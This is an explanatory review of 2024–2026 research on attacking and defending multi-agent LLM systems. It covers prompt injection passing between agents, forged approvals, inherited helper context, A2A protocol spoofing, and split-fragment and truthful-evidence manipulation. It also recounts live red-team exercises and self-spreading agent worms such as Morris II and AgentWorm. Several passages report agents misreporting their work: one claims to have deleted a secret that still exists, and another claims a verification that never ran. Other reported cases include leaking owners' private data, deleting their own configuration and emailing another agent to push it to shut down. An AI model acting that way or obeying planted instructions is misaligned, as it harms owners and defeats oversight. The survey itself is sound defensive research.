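One agent's refusal didn't always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coder refused to write malicious code, so the agent that reads files wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it. Another agent then ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coder put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to go ahead. Triedman and colleagues describe these as examples and don't say how often they happened.

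The study's baselines were harmless tasks, direct requests and older injections. None of them tested the fake error on a single agent that can both read pages and run programs, and such an agent might have acted on it too. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a team is more dangerous than one agent with all the same tools. But it does show that a hostile page can still reach the shell when one agent reads pages and another controls the shell, which puts the attack in the class created by combination.

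The models are now outdated, but a later attack, CFH-Hard, follows the same route. Yang and colleagues trace it through honest agents to a coding agent or an email agent. They note that the attacker's influence can also persist in a saved plan and affect later steps.

### Protecting each agent separately

CaMeL is a defence that limits what hostile text can do inside one agent. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which tools the agent may use. A separate model with no tools processes the untrusted material. A hostile page can therefore distort a summary, but it can't add an action to the plan.

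Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked whether a team is safe when every agent in it has this protection. They built a team of agents on GPT-5.2 with an orchestrator, a database reader and a notification sender. Its task was to send a colleague a summary of job applications over Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

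The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans. But the orchestrator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent handles as untrusted reaches the next as a trusted request. They argue that, under mild assumptions, any team of agents with an untrusted data source has this weakness, however well each agent protects itself.

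On their benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, attacks across five models succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to 0.0% with a new version that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the data. Protecting each agent separately therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, but left a gap that an attacker who knew about it could still exploit. The separate channels made agents less able to complete tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The 12.9% figure pools results from models of very different ability, so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

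The researchers switched off CaMeL's optional rules about which data may go to which recipient, because the result would otherwise depend on which rules they wrote. Such a rule might have blocked the email even after the hijack, and an owner can choose rules to suit the job.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes into a six-agent system. The paper opens with an example in which a compliance agent passes a tainted approval to an orchestrator, which sends it on without checking it again. Four changes to the system's architecture together reduced the injection success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

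### Forged approvals and a check outside the model

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) studied a forged approval in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their pipeline, built with the LangGraph framework, a Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor in a fixed order. The Researcher and the Validator run on Gemma 4 31B. Only the Executor can change the data, a store of real company emails. The team ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

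The experiment tested two attacks. In one, a routine that forges approvals replaced the Validator. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed somebody had already approved the task, and the Validator had to judge the Researcher's summary.

The defence operates outside the language models. Before acting, the Executor requires a signed token that can be used once, for one task, and checks the action against a separate policy. Safin and colleagues measure deception of the Validator separately from actual damage. Their Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack skipped or displaced the Validator's genuine review.

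| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out | Validator bypassed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | Token and policy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token and policy | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token, policy and an Observer | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

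The 100% bypass rate was guaranteed because the attack removed the real Validator. The useful result is that a fully compromised reviewer caused no unsafe action once the Executor did its own checks.

Safin and colleagues then tested the token and the policy separately against an attacker who had stolen the signing key. The policy alone stopped every attack, while the token alone stopped none because the attacker could produce valid signatures. This test ran the 60 tasks only once, and it doesn't show that tokens are useless against an attacker without the key.

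In the main runs, the policy was a copy of the answer key used to score the tasks, so it was very unlikely to fail. The researchers repeated the attacks with a short handwritten list of permitted actions and again saw no unsafe actions. They wrote both policies themselves, and results would likely be worse for an owner whose policy has a gap.

The Observer in the last row is one more call to the same model, which deletes false claims of approval before the Validator reads them. Adding it cut the share of legitimate tasks wrongly blocked from 49% to 7%. Attack success was already zero. Without the Observer, the Validator was more likely to reject any task that came with a forged approval, including legitimate ones. With the Observer, it assessed the tasks themselves and approved about 3 of the 72 unsafe ones. The policy check then stopped those, so the system needed that check once the false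 claims were removed.

### What a spawned agent inherits

Many systems let an agent create helpers while it works. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines what a new helper receives from the agent that created it, and demonstrates four weaknesses in OpenClaw.

A helper agent can receive the whole context of the main agent that created it. The researchers told a main agent to read out a particular file whenever it saw a certain keyword, then had it create a helper to tell jokes about history. The helper read out the file when it saw the keyword, although nobody had mentioned the file to it. An instruction planted in the main agent could reach every later helper in the same way.

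Helpers also receive almost all the tools, whatever their job. One with an unrelated task set a disguised program to start at every login, and nothing in OpenClaw stopped it. In the researchers' test, a helper that reported the price of Bitcoin shut down another that tracked it, although neither had authority over the other.

The remaining weakness is that a helper works from a copy of its parent's memory, so later corrections to the parent don't reach it. If the shop's owner deletes a planted instruction from the orchestrator, any helper created before then may still hold the instruction. In Yang and colleagues' terms, these are mostly amplified effects, because the attack already works on one agent and inheritance makes it spread further and last longer.

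Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses with five more models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Qwen3.5-Plus, and concluded that the fault lies in the framework. They gave no success rates. They also assumed that the attacker had already compromised one agent, and they typed the instructions themselves. The demonstrations prove that OpenClaw lacked certain checks, but not that an outsider would often be able to exploit their absence.

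Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, were less exposed. Their helpers start from a prompt written for the job instead of a full copy of the parent's context, and they can't hold a lasting conversation of their own. Cai and colleagues think these frameworks were less exposed because they have fewer features, not because they were deliberately designed for security, so an update could remove the advantage.

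The researchers propose locking each helper's set of tools when it is created, passing on only the memory its role needs, and keeping a shared log of withdrawn information that helpers check before acting. They support each remedy by explaining how it would have blocked their own demonstration, which is weaker evidence than a test.

### Six attacks on the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange work. Each agent publishes a card with its identity, address and abilities, but keeps its inner workings hidden. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried six attacks on the protocol project's own demonstration system, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was adapted to travel, healthcare and finance. They also tested four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter, screening user input.

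| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as success | Success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Registers near-copies of a genuine agent's card | The choosing agent fails to pick out the genuine card | About 82% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Registers an agent that does more than its card admits | The system does not notice | 100% | Not tested |
| Task flooding | Opens many tasks and never supplies the details they wait for | The service stalls | 100% | 85–91% |
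| Cycle overflow | Makes agents wait for one another's answers | No final result before the time limit | 100% | 66–73% |
| Request forgery | Has the host agent forward a link to another agent's internal data | A planted test string comes back | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | Hides a script in a returned document | The marked document reaches the client agent | 100% | 91–94% |

The spoofing rate averaged 82% over five models. Each trial offered one genuine card and ten near-copies, so an agent choosing at random would fail 91% of the time, and the agents did only slightly better than that. A better model may not help much, because a card contains little that its reader could verify. Li and colleagues therefore recommend cards with cryptographic proof of identity, so that the check happens outside the model.

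The 100% results mainly show that a demonstration system had no defence at those points. Some success criteria were also generous. Script injection counted as a success once the document arrived, whether or not a browser ran the script. The evidence for capability cloaking is stronger because Li and colleagues compared the system with a version in which every agent was honest. One cloaked agent lowered the score on ordinary tasks from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

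Cycle overflow depends on interaction, since a single agent has no other agent to wait for. Spoofing attacks the relationship between two agents, so it belongs in the structural class. Request forgery and script injection are old web attacks that now pass through an intermediary, and they may be inherited. Sending the same link straight to the target would show whether the intermediary adds any danger.

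The attacks also worked on other systems. Three of them succeeded every time on a team of agents built with LangGraph, and all six succeeded at least 98% of the time on a rival protocol, ANP.

Attackers may not need to copy a card. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, a small student study with older models, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model a choice between two agents that could book flights. The models chose the one with the more positive description about 98% of the time. Agents show a similar preference for skills with self-promotional descriptions.

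### Harm that needs two fragments

An agent hired this way could contain half of an attack. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put a harmless-looking key in a user's request and a harmless-looking addition in the hidden prompt of one outside agent. A client agent divides the request into parts and sends each to one of several agents. The attack works only if the part with the key reaches the altered agent. Since that agent comes from a third party, this is also a supply-chain attack.

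As controls, the researchers ran each test with neither fragment and with each one alone, as well as with both. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 0% of the time with neither, 5% with the key alone, 3% with the altered prompt alone and 73% with both. Testing either fragment separately would therefore have revealed almost nothing.

The separation was much less clear on smaller models. On Mistral 7B, the altered prompt alone triggered the behaviour in up to half the runs, although Arif and colleagues describe such false activations as near zero.

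The 73% also depends on an assumption about routing. The client agent's router was simulated, with a setting for how strongly the key attracts a request to the altered agent. With that setting at zero, the rate on GPT-5-mini was 22%. Real routers respond to wording, so an attacker might find phrases that attract requests in this way, but the experiment didn't test this on a real router.

Yang and colleagues cite this study as a direct test of an effect created by combination. Its controls prove that the harm needs both fragments, but they don't show that it needs several agents, because the fragments meet inside one agent. An attacker who could send the key straight to that agent wouldn't need the router, so the other agents, if anything, made the attack harder.

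Two defences helped a little. Restricting agents to approved tools reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only the text it needed reduced it to 58%. However, the test counted an attack as successful if the altered agent printed a marker word, which no restriction on tools could prevent. The tool restriction might have done much better in a test where the attack had to delete a file.

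### Misleading a group

Some attacks try to change the conclusion a group of agents reaches. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gave agents different pieces of evidence about a story and had them discuss it and vote. The agent with the key evidence was honest in one condition and lied in the other. Three models each completed 120 stories per condition. A majority of the other agents reached the truth in 72.5% of runs when that agent was honest and 14.2% when it lied.

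This experiment has a matched control, which most studies lack, and it counts whole runs, so one agent that doesn't change its position can't distort the figure. But the change both introduces a lie and removes the most useful true evidence, so the fall of 58 percentage points measures the combined effect.

Colluding agents can mislead a group without lying. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes an attack that arranges only true fragments, such as posts, log entries and news reports, so that the reader infers a cause that doesn't exist. For example, two agents might truthfully report to the shop's orchestrator that the coder changed the price page at ten o'clock and that payments failed at five past. If they leave out a fault at the bank, the orchestrator may blame the coder and undo good work. A filter that checks each message for falsehoods would let both reports through.

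A follow-up from November, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), distinguishes whether each fragment is true from how well the fragments together support a conclusion. It uses real rumours as the attacker's targets and true events as controls, to avoid counting a habit of agreeing with everything as a successful deception. It would also be useful to test a single account posting the same fragments in the same order. If that misled the reader just as often, the collusion would matter less than the arrangement of the fragments.

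### Agents that pass on what misled them

Removing a deceptive agent may come too late if other agents have already accepted its claims. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacking agents, which the adversary controls, from infected agents, which start out uncompromised and later give compromised answers. Unlike self-replicating prompts, this kind of infection can spread without agents copying the attack's text, because an agent only has to adopt a compromised answer and repeat it.

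The researchers compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers to one that also dealt with infected agents. After three rounds of discussion, leaving the infected agents alone made the attack success rate 11% higher for poisoned memory and 30% higher for hostile tools.

Their own defence, INFA-Guard, uses a small neural network to track how each agent's messages change from round to round. It also takes account of who talks to whom, since an infected agent usually exchanges messages with an attacker or another infected agent. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of an honest agent and uses a language model to clean up infected agents' replies, so the team keeps its structure.

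On GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard reduced the success rate of tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1% and of memory attacks from 38.3% to 6.1%. On Qwen3-235B, it reduced the success rate of memory attacks from 44.0% to 8.7%. It usually did better than the six other defences in the comparison, but 3.7% of tool attacks on Qwen3-235B succeeded against it, compared with 0.3% against AgentSafe.

Three of the five tests used quiz questions, where the attack succeeds if agents settle on a wrong answer. By Yang and colleagues' standard, that is a loss of accuracy but not clearly a security failure, so the tool and memory results are more relevant to security. Another limitation is that the detector learned from labelled attacks, and an adaptive attacker would try to write messages unlike them. A policy check like Safin and colleagues' avoids this problem because it doesn't read the messages, but it can only protect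 actions and can't prevent a group of agents from being persuaded of something false.

### When extra agents help

Yang and colleagues point out that interaction can reduce risk as well as increase it, and a few of these experiments show hints of a reduction. Safin and colleagues' Validator rejected every unsafe task that arrived with a forged approval, even with the token and policy switched off. In one of Qiao and colleagues' group chats, one agent gave away a secret, but the other two didn't repeat it. Most of Arif and colleagues' attacks failed with neutral routing, partly because the key often went to an honest agent.

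None of these properly tests whether using more agents makes a system safer. The group chat is a single case on an old, small model. The Validator's record is better evidence, because the same unsafe tasks all went through when the researchers replaced it with the routine that forges approvals. But the forged document was conspicuous, and the Validator was so cautious that it also blocked about half the legitimate work. Safin and colleagues also didn't compare the pipeline with a single agent doing the whole job.

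The position of the extra agent also matters. Safin and colleagues' Validator came before the only agent that could act. The shop's reviewer comes after the coder, so it can keep a bad change out of the shop, but it can't undo a command that the coder has already run.

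## Red-team exercises on live networks of agents

In a live exercise, testers join a running network of agents that already have memories, accounts and working relationships, and try whatever attacks seem likely to succeed. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, researchers chose the agents, their roles and the attack before each run. Microsoft and a group based mainly at Northeastern University both published live exercises in 2026. IBM Research also published penetration tests, in which security staff have permission to try to break into a product.

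### Microsoft's platform of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human owner. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, so it could act without anyone prompting it. The agents could post, comment and vote in a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay one another and trade goods. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of conversation history and reputations based on other agents' votes.

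The platform had some basic guardrails. Agents with low scores lost access to certain tools, each agent had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited tool use. These rules restricted how much an agent could do, but did not check the instructions in the messages it received.

In one attack, the testers sent an agent a message, disguised as a game, with instructions to look up its owner's private wallet data, send the data back and pass the instructions on to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. After six hops, the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. The attack used more than 100 model calls, billed to the victims' owners. A guardrail ended the attack only after every agent had leaked data.

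Another attack spread a false accusation. The testers manipulated one agent into posting that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and add invented support. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. Some agents made up further evidence, and one that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. The testers never posted, and nothing in the thread led back to them.

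The testers also registered three agents with official-sounding names, a technique known as a Sybil attack. Each one wrote to a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it, so an agent that checked the story with them was asking the attacker. One victim heard from all three within eight seconds, then named five accounts it had exchanged private messages with, summarised each conversation, and gave timestamps and message counts. Another victim ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, which could affect its later work. Microsoft Research reports that many agents complied and some resisted, but does not say how many.

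Fake identities are a realistic threat because new agents are easy to create. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Some people may run many agents for honest reasons, but other agents have no easy way to check whether they do.

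The remaining attack obtained private data through an intermediary agent. The victim agent's owner had trusted it with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker told the intermediary that its job was to help the victim settle in, ask about its setup and report back. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire, so the victim had no sign that anyone else was involved. Over five messages, the victim disclosed all four details, and the intermediary passed them to the attacker.

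### How some agents resisted

A few agents on the platform began to act defensively, although nobody had told them to watch for attacks. One had only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data but started posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post in the forum. Other agents later echoed the manifesto when they refused attacks that had previously worked. Microsoft Research also reports that new agents adopted these norms before they encountered any attack.

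The warnings spread through the same forum and voting system as the false accusation. The system rewarded posts that other agents liked, true or not, so an attacker could also try to spread a harmful norm this way.

It is also unclear how much the manifesto helped. Microsoft Research gives no success rates from before and after it appeared, and an agent that quoted it might have refused anyway. Hiding the post from a random half of the agents and then attacking both halves would have given a fair comparison.

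### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller exercise with much more human involvement. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents built with OpenClaw. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory files, unrestricted shell access and membership of a Discord chat server. It could also rewrite its own standing instructions.

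The researchers present eleven case studies, mostly of failures, and five more in which the agents did better than expected. Many involve one agent and one person. For example, one agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole message. Another agent, Ash, detected a stranger who took its owner's display name in their usual channel, but believed the stranger was its owner when they used the same name in a new private channel. It then deleted its memory and configuration files at the stranger's request.

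The cases with more than one agent show how a problem can spread between them. In one, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added harmful instructions disguised as holidays with special rules. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until Ash complied. Ash removed people from the server and sent another agent, Flux, manipulative emails intended to make Flux shut down. Ash also gave the link, unprompted, to a third agent, Jarvis.

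In the initial attack, one person planted instructions in the memory of a single agent, Ash. Sharing the link gave the attacker a possible route to Jarvis, and Shapira and colleagues count this as an extension of the attacker's control. However, the case study does not show Jarvis obeying the document.

In a test after the main two weeks, Ash also spread a false accusation against a named person. A researcher impersonated Ash's owner, described an invented emergency and asked Ash to tell as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

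Earlier attempts to make an agent broadcast a disguised attack on its peers had failed. The agent decoded the hidden text, recognised that it would leak data and refused to publish it. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image. The agents may have been better at spotting technical tricks than at spotting an attack made as a plain request by someone who seemed to be the owner, but two cases with different goals are too few to establish this.

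The case on endless conversations began when the owner of Ash and Flux mistakenly thought the two agents were stuck replying to each other and shut Flux down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The researchers then tried to cause a loop deliberately by telling each agent to respond whenever the other posted. The exchange lasted about an hour before the agents stopped it themselves. In another attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy.

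The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, belonged to the same owner and sometimes helped each other resist the researchers' requests. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira agreed to a similar one. After they read each other's activity summaries, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like social engineering, and Mira promised to stop complying. But the researchers found no record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

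On another occasion, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same Discord account, and each treated the other's agreement as further support. The check would have failed if an impostor really had taken over the account. Microsoft's fake auditors exploited a similar weakness, since several statements count as independent evidence only if they come from different sources.

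According to OpenClaw's security advice, the system isn't meant for several users, and untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to its chat channels. Shapira and colleagues did not follow this advice, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. The exercise is therefore good evidence of what can happen when an owner gives an agent broad access and lets strangers talk to it, but weaker evidence about carefully configured agents or networks that run mostly on their own.

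### Penetration tests of commercial products

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two tests that IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products. The first product was an assistant that fixes bugs reported on GitHub. One or more agents read a report and locate the fault, a judge (either a language model or a simple majority vote) chooses the best analysis, and other agents write the new code.

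An attacker only had to file a bug report and wait for a developer to ask the assistant to handle it. When the report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report. An attacker could also hide instructions in text that the agents read but GitHub's normal view does not display, so a developer who checked the page before approving the work would see nothing wrong. A vote among the agents would probably have offered little protection because they all read the same report, but the testers did not measure this.

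The assistant's developers had restricted it to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could launch other programs. The testers used them to take control of the container in which the assistant ran. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. Existing monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The developers had also assumed that anyone who asked the assistant to review a report was consenting to everything it then did.

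The second product let users build their own agents. Its model identified some requested code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging feature let users run code without involving the model, so even a model that always refused would not have protected the platform. Files also remained in storage between sessions, so a later user might find them.

In Eykholt and colleagues' tests, the severity of an attack depended heavily on what the software around the model allowed, so benchmarks that score only whether a model follows a planted instruction would miss much of this. The testers had access to the GitHub assistant's code, which made their work faster, but they think a determined attacker could have learned enough from its behaviour. The assistant posted detailed feedback after failed attacks, so an attacker could practise on a private project before trying a valuable one.

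Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026. It had more defences than the two commercial products, including sandboxes for tools and lists of who could contact the agent. But its permission rules were so complicated that owners could misconfigure them, and its main session ran outside the sandbox by default. The researchers warned that a hijacked agent could in theory switch off its own protections.

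### What live tests can find

Benchmarks often replace the software that would run the agent in practice with simplified test programs. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that these programs leave out shell access, persistent memory, plugin loading and scheduled tasks. An attack that depends on one of these features can't appear in the results. Live exercises include these features, along with the faults and misconfigurations of a real installation.

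In a live exercise, agents can also add to an attack in ways its designer did not plan. The intermediary, not Microsoft's testers, wrote the questionnaire that drew out the medical details, and it was more convincing than the short instruction the intermediary had received. The fake auditors relied on new agents being able to join at any time, as they can on real platforms. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all existing evaluations fix the membership before a run begins, which would exclude such newcomers.

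One clear success is enough to discover an attack, as Shapira and colleagues argue. They say they did not try to estimate failure rates. A single case can show an owner that a protection has a hole, even if nobody knows how often an attacker would get through it.

### Missing denominators, controls and repeats

An owner deciding which vulnerability to fix first needs to know how often each attack works, and these exercises provide little information about that. "Many agents complied" could mean ten out of twelve or ten out of a hundred. Shapira and colleagues also didn't document every failed attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one found the version that worked, so the published success is the best result of an unknown number of tries.

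Microsoft's attack succeeded on all six agents in the chain, which is the clearest success rate in either exercise, but the result comes from a single chain of messages. Six successes in six independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 54%, and these trials weren't fully independent because each agent received the message from the one before. Microsoft Research also doesn't say how it chose the six agents from more than 100 or which models those agents used.

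Repeating an attack on the same network is difficult because the attack changes the network. Microsoft's attacks prompted the discussion that led to the privacy manifesto, and some agents then refused attacks that had worked before. Software updates can change the network too. In the OpenClaw exercise, an update on 10 February fixed scheduled tasks that had often failed to run, so agents tested before and after it had different abilities. Cost also limits repetition on hosted commercial products. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that testers may have no access to the code, must pay for every exchange, and must stay within the service's rate limits.

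Tests need to be repeated because agents don't behave the same way every time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found damage across all the model families it tested, but no task that caused damage in every run. A clean result from one run is therefore weak evidence of safety, and one successful attack doesn't show how often the attack works. The study also cautions against judging an agent by its transcript alone, since the transcript can contradict the true state of the system. This happened in both live exercises. Ash said it had deleted a secret that was still in the owner's mailbox, and one of Microsoft's agents claimed to have completed a verification that did not appear in the logs.

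### Whether isolated agents could reproduce Microsoft's attacks

Microsoft Research says that none of its findings "can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation". If "in isolation" means without messages from peers, this is true but not very informative. A tester could test much of what happened on the platform with a single agent by writing the messages that a peer would send.

| Attack | What a test of one agent could show | What needs a network | Useful matched control |
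|---|---|---|---|
| Message that agents passed on | Whether the agent leaks the data and forwards the message | The circular path and the total cost to the owners | The same request for data, without the instruction to forward it |
| False accusation | Whether the agent posts or supports the claim | Comments and votes that encourage more comments and votes | A harmless post with the same early upvotes |
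| Three fake auditors | Whether the agent discloses data when three accounts support one another | Little, since the attacker controls all three accounts | The same request from one account |
| Unwitting intermediary | Whether the agent answers a peer's questionnaire | An honest agent rewriting the request and hiding its origin | The attacker asking the victim directly |

The fake auditors are the clearest counterexample, because a tester could script all three accounts and run the test thousands of times on a single victim. Comparing those runs with runs that use only one account would show whether the appearance of agreement helped obtain the data. Microsoft Research does not report that comparison.

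The statement applies best to the false accusation, because the size of the reaction depended on many agents responding to one another. Even there, knowing how many comments an ordinary popular post received would help, because an agent that writes 108 comments on one thread may do the same on harmless subjects.

For the other two attacks, the answer depends on what counts as the result. A single agent can reveal its owner's data, but it can't keep a message circulating among its peers or disguise who first asked for the data. In Yang and colleagues' classification, the leaks might be inherited from individual agents, while the spread and the loss of provenance depend on interaction. Microsoft Research's evidence doesn't separate the two classes.

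A better argument that these attacks need a network is that, after weeks of exchanges, an agent may trust a peer in a way that a fresh agent would not. A short scripted test would miss this. Testers could check by copying an agent's accumulated memory into an isolated system and comparing its responses with those of a fresh agent that received the same messages. Microsoft Research has shown that these attacks work on a network, but without such a comparison it has not shown that all of them need one.

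### Turning discoveries into controlled tests

Microsoft Research calls for controlled benchmarks to measure the risks it found. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of such tests. It repeats each simulation several times and changes only how the agents interact, such as who can message whom, while keeping their roles, prompts and goals fixed. Researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the interaction, but they have to decide in advance which failures to look for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects future research on failures that emerge between agents to combine theory, simulation, adversarial attacks and field tests.

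*AutoRedClaw* (2026) used automated attackers to search for weaknesses in individual agents, OpenClaw and others like it, then saved a set of the resulting attacks as a fixed benchmark so that tests could be repeated. The saved injection attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 62.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 40.0% and 25.2% on the older DTap benchmark. Some of the increase may come from saving attacks that had already worked.

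The same approach would be harder for a network. Saving the false accusation as a test case would preserve the attacker's post, but a tester would also have to save the histories of the agents that wrote the 299 comments.

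## Self-spreading attacks: experiments and epidemic models

The relay message in Microsoft's exercise travelled between agents without further help from its writers. Worms such as Shai-Hulud are self-copying programs, but a worm for AI agents can be only text. Each agent that reads the text has to leave a working copy where another agent will read it, or the chain ends. The text usually also carries a payload, which is whatever the attacker wants each infected agent to do.

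### Three demonstrations from 2024

In 2024, researchers first showed that such chains were possible, in settings they had built themselves. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated 256 agents that chatted in random pairs. Each agent kept an album of recent pictures. In every chat, one agent chose a picture from its album and the other saved a copy. The researchers altered a picture so that agents tended to choose it whatever the subject, and to produce a particular harmful sentence when they saw it. They put the picture in one agent's album, and by the 16th round roughly 90% of the agents had produced the sentence.

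In the best-known run, nearly all of a million agents produced the sentence within 32 rounds. To save computing, the researchers started that run with the picture in 1,024 agents' albums rather than just one. They also had full access to the small open models the agents ran on, and the agents did nothing but chat.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email assistant that looks up related old messages before it drafts a new one. Their worm, Morris II, is an email that gets stored with the old messages. When the assistant retrieves it for a draft, the model copies the worm into the draft, along with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant then stores the new email, and the cycle can repeat.

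The researchers tested Morris II on the mailboxes of 20 employees of the energy company Enron, with 100 emails from each. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails per draft, the whole sequence worked in about one in five replies. Success depended largely on whether the assistant retrieved the worm, which was far more likely if the email opened with a paragraph about Enron than with a general greeting. In a separate test that guaranteed retrieval, the worm still copied itself and delivered its payload more than 90% of the time at the 11th hop, and between 40% and 80% of the time at the 20th. A filter that looked for text the model had copied from its input caught every worm, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless messages.

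The researchers call Morris II a zero-click worm. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), "zero-click" means only that the recipient does not have to open an attachment or follow a link. The email program must still store, retrieve and process the hostile message automatically. Nobody has seen Morris II spread on public email.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared a self-copying attack with a non-copying control in chains of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents, where each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. The self-copying attack could continue down the chain, whereas the control rarely got past the second agent.

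They also simulated a town of GPT-4o characters and started an outbreak by overwriting one character's instructions. The infection reached all 10 characters in about five turns, and all 20 in a larger town in about six. The spread relied on manipulating the characters' memory. Each character recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from a language model, and the attack got that model to give its text the top score. Without this manipulation, the infection died out after three turns.

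Later demonstrations used more realistic agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports an automated search for messages that make an agent perform an action and pass the message on. The search used Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested each message over only two hops.

### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked an unmodified copy of OpenClaw on a private network. They first called the attack ClawWorm. It has three phases:

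1. *Persistence.* An infected agent persuades its target to add the attack's text to its configuration file, AGENTS.md.
2. *Execution.* When the target restarts, it reads the text as its own standing instructions and carries out the payload.
3. *Propagation.* Another passage in the same file makes the target pass the attack on whenever it is active in a shared chat.

An infected agent can spread AgentWorm by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a malicious skill, or sending the text directly in a message. When AgentWorm spreads through a skill, it is both a supply-chain attack and a multi-agent attack.

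The researchers also used three types of payload, which collected details about the machine, used up its computing resources, or fetched further commands from the attacker. They ran 50 trials for each combination of route, payload and model, or 2,250 in all. The table gives the share of trials in which all three phases succeeded.

| Route | Minimax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Nemotron-3-Super | Kimi-K2.5 | All five |
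|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 66% | 73% | 39% | 42% | 37% | 51% |
| Skill | 91% | 89% | 90% | 87% | 53% | 82% |
| Direct message | 96% | 71% | 39% | 39% | 31% | 55% |
| All routes | 84% | 78% | 56% | 56% | 40% | 63% |

An attack's success can depend heavily on its route. GLM-5 resisted most attacks from web pages and messages, but 90% of those from skills succeeded, so a tester who tried only messages would have thought the model fairly safe.

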